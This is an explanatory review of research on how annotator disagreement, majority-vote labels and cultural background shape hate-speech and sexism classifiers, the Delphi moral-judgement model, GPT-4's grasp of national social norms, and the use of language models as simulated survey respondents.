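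Perspective API's scores agreed best with majority judgements in Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those in Oceania and the East Asian group. This also complicates the idea that moderation tools impose Western standards on everyone else. Davani and colleagues suggest that the scores follow this pattern because many of the crowdworkers who label data for such tools live in the Global South. They are particularly concerned about the tool's low agreement with North Americans, since they assume that North American websites are its main users.

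All the comments came from existing English datasets, which probably contain few insults specific to countries such as Ghana or Vietnam. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) partly addresses this gap. Its 1,580 posts include 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Every post has five labels, one from each of these countries and one from the United States. A developer can choose the label for the country where people will use the model, although each label still combines the answers of that country's raters.

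### When the people a post attacks are a minority of its raters

A country's label can still misrepresent the views of the people a post attacks. *When the Majority is Wrong* argues that their judgement deserves special attention because they suffer the harm and usually have more experience of that kind of insult. The researchers built a model that predicts which group a post targets and how offensive raters from that group would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions missed the targeted group's average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a baseline model that ignored who the raters were.

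Knowing one fact about a rater's background barely helped predict their ratings. Predictions from the text alone were off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding the rater's race left the error at 0.88, and the other single demographic facts did not reduce it either. A full set of demographic answers reduced it to 0.79, and adding survey answers, such as whether the rater considered toxic posts a problem, reduced it to 0.69. The survey questions are also less intrusive than questions about sexual orientation or religion.

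Giving targeted groups the final say would also require someone to decide whose objections count, since the groups that the model identified as targets included teenagers and racists as well as Syrians and Brazilians. Some posts also set two groups against each other. The researchers propose only that posts on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority be flagged and sent to human moderators. They also warn against treating a group as having one opinion, and their model predicts how much a group's members will disagree.

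This problem calls for the opposite correction to dialect bias. Speakers of African American English lose harmless posts that outsiders mistake for insults, while a targeted group may have to live with harmful posts because outsiders miss the insult. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, making a system less sensitive reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. They tested five freely available moderation systems in eleven languages on how well they distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language, so changing its threshold could not have fixed the problem. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company. The team proposes training systems to recognise harmful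 behaviour, but this approach remains untested.

### A dataset in which half the posts are disputed

If majority labels hide minority views, a model trained on all the votes might recover them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Crowdworkers disagreed on the label for 48.7% of posts in the training set.

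One version of BERT, a language model often used for classification, learned from majority labels, and a second learned from soft labels. A third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to produce its final answer.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater outputs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
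| Answers on disputed posts that match a dissenting rater | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hate/offensive split | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Accuracy fell by at least 22 points on disputed posts with every method the researchers used. They conclude that better training cannot solve the problem and that the labelling process has to change. But the study, like the standard emotion test, counted an answer as correct only if it matched the majority label, so it could not have detected a model that had learned the minority's view.

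The scoring also makes a large drop almost inevitable. If a disputed post has a majority label, its three raters must have split two to one. A rater chosen at random would therefore match the majority label on 100% of agreed posts but 67% of disputed ones, a drop of 33 points. On disputed posts, the first model agreed with the raters more often than they agreed with each other. It would match a randomly chosen rater about 48% of the time (⅔ × 57.9% + ⅓ × 29.1%), whereas two of the raters would match each other 33% of the time.

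The first model was wrong about 42.1% of disputed posts by the majority's standard. If the 29.1% in the table refers to the same posts, about 69% of these errors repeated the dissenting rater's answer, compared with 50% if the model had picked one of the two remaining labels at random. Pandey and colleagues found a similar pattern in emotion recognition. (Muhumuza and colleagues write that roughly 70% of answers on disputed posts matched the majority, but this conflicts with their accuracy figures of 54.5% to 57.9%.)

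Soft labels could hardly have raised accuracy here, because even a model that perfectly reproduces a two-to-one split ranks the majority label first. To see whether soft labels helped, the researchers would have had to compare the predicted proportions with the actual votes.

The third model discarded most of what it had learned about individual raters when it averaged its outputs for them. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a method that lets the user choose which raters count. Averaging may also explain much of the model's lower confidence, since confident outputs that contradict each other produce an uncertain average. The result is a good reason to be cautious about averaging, but not about per-rater models in general.

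Muhumuza and colleagues also found that in 42.6% of disputed test posts, raters were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive", which they take as a sign that people draw the line in different places. In the other 57.4%, at least one rater called the post normal, and those disputes matter more to a platform that has to decide whether to act at all. Posts with the majority label "offensive" were disputed most often, at 67.9%, but this would be likely even if raters shared one standard and sometimes made mistakes, because "offensive" is the middle category and a rater can err in either direction.

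With three raters per post, it is hard to rule out carelessness as a cause of disagreement. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, so the researchers divided the number of words that both raters in a pair marked by the number that either marked. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Raters who disagreed had therefore usually noticed the same words, which makes misreading less likely. But a rater could highlight an obvious slur and then choose between "hate speech" and "offensive" without much thought. The dataset also doesn't record the raters' backgrounds, so it can't show whether lasting differences between them are personal or cultural.

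### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, published in November, did more to distinguish careless rating from real disagreement. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three people from each country judged whether the comments in their own dialect were sexist towards women. The nine raters correctly judged 98.3% of hidden test comments with clear answers, and they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time when shown a comment again. Even so, the three raters judging a comment disagreed in 34.1% of cases.

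The repeated comments can be used to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement came from accidental slips. Raters gave two different answers to about 6.6% of these comments, as expected if each answer has a 3.4% chance of being a slip. With that chance of a slip, three people with identical standards would disagree on about 10% of comments, less than a third of the observed figure. The estimate is probably low, because people slip more often on borderline comments and only 96 comments were repeats. But it suggests that most of the disagreement was sincere. In Morocco, one rater called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist.

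We can't tell from the study whether Saudis and Moroccans have different standards, because raters from different countries never judged the same comment. Three people aged 20 to 31 can't represent a country either. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have each country's raters judge some of the other countries' comments.

The researchers found a difference between local raters and a general-purpose model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT, an Arabic model trained on the raters' labels, had similar overall scores but made opposite kinds of errors. AraBERT and a similar model tended to miss sexism without open insults, such as statements that a wife's duty is to obey. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments, although its instructions included the definition of sexism that the raters had used. The researchers examined 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both Arabic models classified correctly.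 Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as a reminder that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three raters had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist.

Bazaid and Zubiaga leave open whether this reflects a bias against religious content or a different view of gender roles. Either way, a platform using the model would remove advice that local raters accept. The raters' view isn't automatically right, and other people in the same countries might call such advice sexist. The comparison shows that giving the model a written definition did not make it apply the raters' standard, while the Arabic models came closer to that standard on this kind of comment after training on the raters' labels.

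This study also tested soft labels more fairly than the HateXplain study did, by comparing the predicted share of "sexist" votes with the actual share. Soft labels brought the Arabic models closer to the raters on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further from the raters on unanimous comments in six. The main effect was to make the models less confident about all comments. The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would dispute. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the best model identified the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple word-counting method. Both *When the Majority is Wrong* and Muhumuza and colleagues recommend sending contested posts to human moderators, but on this evidence software can't yet find those posts reliably.

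### One written rule for everyone

A platform might reply that it wants raters to apply its policy equally to every user, not give their own opinions, and that a rater who departs from the policy has made a mistake. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this approach prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply a single view set out in guidelines. They distinguish it from descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views so that researchers can study how these vary. They argue that dataset builders should choose one or the other, because labels collected without a clear choice neither record people's beliefs nor reflect a consistent rule.

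Researchers divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group judge the same 200 tweets. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful, and their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.20). The second group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group had to decide whether tweets met "the criteria for hate speech" but received only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, so the definition did not improve agreement. In Davani and colleagues' study, half of the raters received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, and regional differences were only slightly smaller among them than among the other raters.

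The platform's reply is strongest when raters can apply the rule from the material they are shown and the company has the authority to set it. If a forum bans posts that give out someone's home address, a rater who lets one through has made an error, whatever that rater thinks of the ban. Röttger and colleagues add that users can read and challenge a written rule, but not a standard that is implicit in thousands of votes. The reply is also strong where people already agree. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in which people in all eight countries considered support for mass murder very harmful but differed widely about sexually explicit language.

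Evidence that groups disagree doesn't refute the reply either. Davani and colleagues write that moderation policy shouldn't necessarily differ for a group that is more likely to find content offensive. A platform can know that Brazilians are stricter on average than New Zealanders and still have good reasons to give both the same rule.

The argument is weaker when the rule contains a social judgement. The Arabic raters had detailed guidelines, with eight types of sexism, examples in their dialect and pairs of similar comments in which only one was sexist. They labelled the clear cases almost perfectly, so they had understood the instructions, yet they disagreed about a third of the comments. The guidelines counted a comment as sexist if it demeaned women or reinforced stereotypes about them. Two people can follow that rule faithfully and still disagree about whether praise for obedient wives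 is demeaning.

A company could avoid such disputes with a more mechanical rule, but the outcome may be less fair. If raters had to label every post that contains a word from a list of slurs, they would agree almost perfectly, but the classifier would remove posts in which Black or gay users repeat slurs they have reclaimed, along with posts meant to hurt them. The tweets in Röttger and colleagues' experiment came from the smaller of the two collections in which Sap and colleagues found dialect bias. A kappa of 0.78 on those tweets is evidence that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines treated the dialect fairly. If the company made an exception for reclaimed slurs, raters would need to know who is speaking and to whom, and would again have to make a social judgement.

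When raters disagree about what counts as hate speech, a written rule leaves the decision to whoever writes it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must decide which belief the guidelines will encode, and that this can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the decision. A team of policy writers at one company's headquarters may well be less varied than the raters whose disagreement the company wants to remove.

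Better records could at least show why raters disagree. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters usually don't note which guideline they relied on for each post. The paper proposes that they record it every time, as one project on antisemitism already requires. If two raters cite different guidelines for the same post, the company may need to clarify which one takes priority. If they cite the same guideline and still disagree, its wording may depend on a standard they don't share.

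## Delphi: a model trained to say what is right and wrong

Delphi, which researchers in Seattle released in October 2021, applied a single standard to almost any act that a user could describe. Its answer to "killing a bear" was "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changed the answer to "it's okay", but adding "to please a child" instead made it "it's wrong" again. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team trained the model on examples instead of programming it with moral principles because people have never agreed on the principles, and because the team thought that scientists alone should not choose them for everyone else. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), states that the people who supplied the examples were mainly "educated, white crowdworkers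 in the US".

### How a rule of thumb became training data

Delphi learned from Commonsense Norm Bank, which the team assembled from five existing datasets:

| Source | Contents | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of thumb for everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| SCRUPLES | Pairs of actions, one less ethical than the other | 28,296 |
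| SBIC | Online posts rated for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday cases | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry 101 therefore supplies 87% of the total. It starts from 104,000 situations taken from an advice column, a collection of short stories, and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations. Each rule combines a judgement, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". The dataset classifies each rule by 12 attributes, including whether the action is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel about it.

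For the correct answer, Jiang and colleagues kept the crowdworker's own phrase from each rule, such as "it's rude", and a label of good, bad, or discretionary (up to the individual). They left out the attribute for cultural pressure, which might have helped separate local customs from more general rules.

The 1.7 million entries come from far fewer human judgements. The team turned each rule into several entries by rephrasing the action as a question, adding the original situation, or reversing the judgement automatically. For example, the rule "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" also became "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the correct answer "No, it's ok". Social Chemistry 101 has 292,000 rules, so each one produced about five entries.

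Most of these labels also rest on one person's opinion. The dataset has 365,000 sets of attributes for its 292,000 rules. If every rule has at least one set, at least three quarters have exactly one, so their labels could not have been decided by a vote. Training can erase a minority's view even without a vote, as in the example of jokes about a saint.

The builders of ETHICS removed disagreement at an earlier stage. They deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

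### What the accuracy figure measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. These two figures come from different tests:

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an act good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 41.7% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
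| Label an act bad or not bad | 93.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a stated rule | 98.0% | 68.1% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Raters accept the written answer about an act | 91.2% | – | 83.9% | – |
| Raters accept the written answer about a rule | 94.3% | – | 81.6% | – |

Delphi's 92.8% is the average of the last two rows, where a majority of three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of the second and third rows, where a program compared labels. Delphi averages 95.8% on those two rows, so comparing 92.8% with 60.2% did not put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But in the journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions matched crowdworkers' labels, when it is the rate at which other crowdworkers judged its answers plausible.

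The difference matters when a question has more than one acceptable answer. Raters accepted 83.9% of GPT-3's written answers about acts, although only 78.8% pointed in the same direction as the stored label. Unless the automatic matching misread some of the wording, raters accepted answers that contradicted the label in at least one case in twenty.

The first two rows also show that about two thirds of Delphi's errors on the three-way test disappear once "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer. Jiang and colleagues merge the two because the boundary is often unclear, as with eating apples. But people can also disagree about whether an act, such as marrying within one's religion, is admirable or just a personal choice, and the merged score leaves out these disagreements.

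The test was also fairly easy. A version of the model trained on 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 entries, scored 86.9%. Most of the entries must therefore concern acts that a language model can classify with little further training.

### Four million questions from the public

The team put Delphi online, and by 2022 the public had sent it more than four million queries. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Delphi answered "it's reasonable" when asked about spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children. It also rated $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. According to the Carnegie article, users also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. Within days the website carried a disclaimer,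 and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

Few of these answers are evidence of cultural bias. Hardly any crowdworker in any country would approve of genocide if it created jobs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi makes mistakes people rarely make.

Other errors do reflect who supplied the data. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka was "it is normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. The answer fits American table manners instead. The model had learned some foreign customs, such as that a greeting kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but its knowledge of them was patchy.

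The team also tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Many of the original errors may therefore have come from ambiguous wording. "Homeless people have the right to equal pay" can be a moral claim or a description of how they are treated, and Delphi's training data did not distinguish the two.

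### Describing a moral view and endorsing it

The best-known criticism of the project centers on the same ambiguity. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a model like Delphi is unsafe however accurate it is.

They first point out that the model estimates how likely each judgement is, given a description of a situation. Even if it did this perfectly, it could only give the answers that the same crowdworkers would have given if polled at the time. The crowdworkers were overwhelmingly White and American in the source datasets that report their demographics, and many of the situations came from Reddit. Jiang and colleagues now accept all of this.

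Talat and colleagues then distinguish describing a moral view from endorsing it. A pollster who reports that most of the people interviewed think an act is wrong only describes their view. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without mentioning whose opinion that is. Talat and colleagues hold that any such sentence ranks acts as better or worse and so tells the user what to do, whatever Delphi's builders intended. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the builders collected descriptive labels but produced a model that works like a prescriptive rule.

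Rewording Delphi's answers would answer part of this objection. A model could easily print "Most of the American raters in our data would call this rude," which describes the raters' opinion. But the wording makes no difference when another program uses the output. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing model, and they cite a project that used it to steer software agents in a text-based game. In both cases, the raters' opinion becomes the standard the other system has to meet.

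Talat and colleagues also argue that the average opinion at one moment can't stand in for the way people work out their ethics, which is through debate and dissent from accepted norms. Averaging also hides where a judgement comes from. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant. The first is a religious rule, and the second is health advice. A user who saw only the answer couldn't tell which kind of reason was behind it, or whether it applied to them.

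They add that nobody can hold a model responsible for a verdict or argue with it. This objection is the hardest to address by technical means. Showing users what share of Delphi's raters took each side, and who those raters were, would answer most of the others, but still nobody would be accountable to users for the model's mistakes.

### The reply and the changes

Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi only describes moral opinion. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find shared moral principles by collecting many people's judgements of particular cases. They cite Talat and colleagues for the view that morality is too personal for such a project to succeed, and reply that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between moral systems. This is a good reply for acts such as murder, but it doesn't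 help with table manners or with the boundary between a duty and a private choice.

The journal version makes more modest claims than the earlier paper, which presented Norm Bank as "representative of people's morality and ethics". The later version refers to "particular participants' moral judgements", describes Delphi as predicting the views of people in the United States, and has a section on the model's limited cultural awareness. It also states that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions.

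For Delphi+, a revised version of the model, the team took 78,131 queries from the public website, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and paid raters to correct Delphi's answers. Errors on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The new data covered subjects that the original data neglected, but Jiang and colleagues don't report recruiting raters from neglected groups or from other countries. The raters also saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

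The second change, Delphi-Hybrid, adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The program collects Delphi's verdicts on a query, its parts and paraphrases. It adds the verdicts that follow from the rules, then looks for the largest set that don't contradict each other. Delphi alone labelled "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but the hybrid labelled it negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on a set of difficult, morally charged queries and fell by 2.0 points on Norm Bank.

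### Social norms from films in four countries

A model trained on text from all over the web might do better if a narrow group of raters were the whole problem. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4. They used plot summaries from English Wikipedia for 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States, whereas other researchers had mostly given language models survey questions about values.

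Three people with a background in the country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb, in the format of Social Chemistry 101. GPT-4 wrote five rules per film without an assigned cultural perspective, and five more as "someone with" that country's background. Five other people from the country then rated each rule from 1 to 5, once for accuracy and once for how specific it was to their culture.

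GPT-4's rules were about as accurate as people's. The average was at least 3.8 in every country, and people's rules scored significantly higher only for China, by 0.2 points. But GPT-4's rules were slightly more generic (a coefficient of 0.17 on the five-point scale), and naming the country in the prompt didn't remove the difference. A model can score well on accuracy by stating norms that nearly everyone accepts, much as Delphi could score well on a test made up largely of easy cases.

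Clearer departures appeared when the researchers asked GPT-4 how strongly someone from each country would agree with a rule:

| Rule | GPT-4 answering for the country | Raters from the country |
|---|---|---|
| "It is bad to work all of the time" (China) | Most often disagreed | Agreed moderately |
| "It is not encouraged to live alone as a young bachelor" (Iran) | Mostly agreed strongly | Varied considerably |
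| "It is commendable to marry within your own religion" (India) | Agreed strongly | Agreed strongly, but considered the rule a stereotype |

In the Iranian case, GPT-4 assigned one opinion to people who were divided, much as a single label does. The examples illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, because Liu and colleagues looked for such cases among 338 rules they had selected as stereotypical, and each rule had only five human ratings. Most of the raters lived in English-speaking countries, and their views may differ from those of people in Tehran or Chengdu.

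When GPT-4 was given no background, its answers were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. The distances were 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China, where 0 means identical answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model is most aligned with the United States. But the test compares GPT-4 with its own impressions of the four nationalities. If its picture of Chinese people is a caricature, as the rule about work suggests, part of the 0.33 distance comes from that caricature.

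### A wrong majority and an ignored minority

Like Delphi, several benchmarks accept only one answer per question. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 20 benchmarks that test how language models handle culture. They fault seven for reducing moral reasoning to rating scales or simple choices, and write that six of the seven treat a majority vote as the correct answer. Those six include Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, which together make up 95% of Norm Bank. The reviewers picked the benchmarks by hand, so the six-in-seven share can't be generalised to the whole field.

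"Majority vote" doesn't quite describe how Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories were labelled. Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have only one set of labels, and the reviewers themselves praise it elsewhere for keeping graded judgements. In Moral Stories, the labels come from the writing task, in which crowdworkers wrote one action that followed a norm and another that broke it. The reviewers' broader complaint still applies to both datasets, since a model trained or tested on them has one correct answer to find. They argue that anthropologists see disagreement as a basic feature of cultural life, while in these benchmarks it counts as noise.

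Critics of such datasets often confuse two faults that need different remedies. One is ignoring a minority's view, as happened with Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand. India has over a billion people, but Indians were at most a small minority of the raters. The American raters were right about their own manners. A developer could fix this error by recruiting raters in India and keeping their answers separate.

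The majority may be wrong about the Indian rule on marrying within one's religion. In this case the raters did come from India, and they agreed. Anyone who thinks interfaith couples deserve the same respect will say the raters are mistaken, and recruiting more people who share the raters' view would only make the model more confident. This objection is a moral argument, which counting votes can't settle. Some philosophers would reply that there is no moral truth beyond what a society accepts, so a majority can be out of date or inconsistent but not simply wrong. Jiang and colleagues avoid taking sides on this question, except in their human-rights test, which counts every disagreement with the Declaration as an error.

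The two remedies can also work against each other. Giving each group its own answer key protects customs that outsiders overlook, but also protects the group's prejudices against its own members. Overruling the raters with fixed principles limits prejudice, but whoever picks the principles may overrule a minority whose customs they don't understand. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles and common opinion correcting each other. Delphi-Hybrid does a little of this. Its rule against killing can overturn a verdict that excuses genocide, but none of its ten rules concerns table manners, so it can't correct the answer about the left hand.

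## Language models asked to speak for a country or group

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as someone from China or Iran to find out how much the model had learned about social norms. Other people use the same kind of prompt to replace survey respondents. They describe a person or group to a language model, ask it a survey question, and use the reply in place of a human one, which researchers call silicon sampling. *Synthetic respondents*, a researcher's online notes on the subject, distinguishes two forms. One tries to reproduce how a group's answers are spread, for example how Republicans aged 30 to 45 would answer a question about immigration. The other, a "digital twin", imitates a particular person using demographic details or earlier answers.

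Asking a language model to speak for a group could, in principle, correct the main fault of a single label, since the same model can give a different answer for each country or religion. But nobody from the group takes part, so the answer may differ from what its members would say.

### Why people use simulated respondents

Opinion polls are getting harder to run because of rising costs, falling response rates and poor coverage of important demographic groups, according to Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*. Companies have similar reasons to avoid asking people, and Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, mention "synthetic users" that stand in for people in product development and marketing. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), survey organisations, market-research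 firms and startups now build synthetic respondents from real people's data. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) finds that models understate the variety of Americans' views on climate, and warns that systems already in use at US federal agencies could carry the same distortion into policy.

The best evidence in favour of the practice comes from experiments on persuasion and similar subjects. According to an article from QUT, an Australian university, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants in the United States. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and asked it to predict the results. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual results, and often identified which interventions worked better. But a model can rank interventions correctly for Americans in general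 without correctly predicting how Americans differ from each other, or how people elsewhere would react.

### Ten models, six prompts and ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor tested how well models reproduce the shared answers of whole countries. They selected 146 questions in 12 domains, such as religion, migration and corruption, from the World Values Survey, in which people in 65 countries answer the same questions. They compared five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) with five more diverse ones (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). The chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups is about 1% in Japan and 66% in Peru.

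In the basic prompt, Pothugunta and Lalor asked how "someone from" the country would answer. In the other five, they varied the instructions, for example by telling the model to play a citizen of the country or to think step by step before replying. Ten models answered all six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so each model gave its most likely reply.

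They then applied cultural consensus theory to each country and domain twice, once to the people's answers and once to the models'. This gave two answer keys, which they compared with two measures. The first, consensus consistency, is the share of questions on which the keys match after rounding to the nearest answer option. The second compares how strongly the answers cluster. It starts from the share of agreement that the first pattern accounts for, which is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all:

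VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

The difference in variance is the models' VE minus the people's. A positive value means the models agree with each other more than people in the country do.

In the earlier example with six raters, the first eigenvalue was 4 and the eigenvalues summed to 6, so VE was 0.67. Six models that all answered according to the majority's key, P, would have a VE of 1, a difference of +0.33. Their consistency would also be 1, because the one-key method infers P for the people too. The disappearance of the two Q raters would therefore show up in the VE difference but not in the consistency score.

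The averages for six of the domains were:

| Domain | Consistency, less diverse countries | Consistency, more diverse countries | Difference in variance, less diverse | Difference in variance, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.880 | 0.800 | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.800 | 1.000 | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Science and technology | 0.480 | 0.360 | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Economic values | 0.320 | 0.280 | +0.082 | +0.139 |
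| Ethical values and norms | 0.495 | 0.337 | −0.216 | −0.101 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.360 | 0.440 | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption, the models' answers were mostly right but agreed more than people's do, a pattern Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. The questions ask how many people in a group, such as business executives or journalists, are corrupt. There were five questions in each of five countries, so a consistency of 0.88 means that the answer keys matched on 22 of 25. A company that relied on these models would learn the typical Mexican's opinion of journalists but overestimate how much Mexicans agree on it.

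On science and technology, the models also agreed with each other more than people did, but their answer key matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions. This looks like the worst of the patterns, because a user who took agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would trust a wrong answer. However, part of the contrast with corruption comes from the answer scales. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten, and an answer one point off counts as a complete miss. If the models' average is 0.6 points away from the people's on the ten-point scale, the two will round to different whole numbers about 60% of the time. An error of the same relative size on the four-point scale is 0.2 points, which changes the rounded answer only about 20% of the time. The models' answers on science may therefore have been closer to people's than the figures suggest.

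The models agreed with each other less than people did on happiness and well-being, at least in the less diverse countries. The domain's name is misleading, because its questions cover household circumstances rather than social judgements: how often the respondent's family went without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Most of the less diverse countries in the sample are also rich, so many people there would answer "never" to nearly everything. The larger gap in those countries could therefore reflect wealth as easily as culture, although it was the only difference between the two sets of countries that clearly remained significant after correction for testing 12 domains. Pothugunta and Lalor also acknowledge that the theory reveals little about individuals when everybody answers alike. Ethical values are a better example of too little agreement among models,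 because they depend on what people think is right.

### What sixty replies can represent

A group of 60 people differs in age, income, faith and experience, but Pothugunta and Lalor's prompts mention none of these. Suppose that 70% of Greeks would give one answer to a question and 30% another. A model that knew these percentages, when asked how "someone from Greece" would answer, should give the 70% answer because it is the most likely to be right. Sixty such replies would be identical, so the difference in variance would indicate a severe loss of diversity. The same model might still give the correct percentages if a researcher asked for them, as Gong and colleagues do in their polling study.

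The variation that does appear among the 60 has little to do with Greeks either. Five of the ten models are from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, so many share training methods and probably data. The ten also vary greatly in ability. When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each model separately, two of the smallest, Qwen 7B and Phi-3, often had the weakest fit. If a small model answers a question about life in Greece poorly and a large one answers it well, their disagreement lowers the models' VE but doesn't correspond to any disagreement between people.

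The measure is therefore weak evidence of what models know about a country's divisions, but better evidence of what users get from this kind of prompt. Someone who asks ten models how a Peruvian would answer and reports the replies as a small Peruvian sample will usually overstate agreement. The difference in variance was positive in 10 of the 12 domains for the more diverse countries and in 8 for the others. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones might choose better answers, but they would still tend to give the same answer each time if the prompt asks only for a typical citizen.

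### Predictions for groups within a country

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested whether describing people in more detail improves models' answers, using three leading models and ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The prompts described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and the questions covered seven topics, including health, crime, politics and values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average.

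The models may still have had some accurate information about the groups. Suppose 50% of the whole population supports a policy, and 56% of a particular group does. Using the population average as the prediction for the group would miss by 6 points. A model might correctly predict that the group is 6 points more favourable than the population as a whole, but overestimate overall support at 62%. It would then predict 68% for the group and miss by 12 points. The error comes from the overall estimate, so it shifts the predictions for every group by the same amount.

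*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that such errors are common and that real data can remove much of them. It measures a prediction by how many members of the group a pollster would have to interview to get an equally good estimate. The last column below gives the typical sampling error of a poll of that size on a question that splits the group evenly.

| Prediction for a group | Worth in respondents | Typical error of such a poll |
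|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna, without survey results | 6 | 20 points |
| The survey's overall result | 15 | 13 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, without survey results | 27 | 10 points |
| Overall result plus the gap Claude Fable 5.2 predicted | 116 | 5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with the overall result in its prompt | 163 | 4 points |

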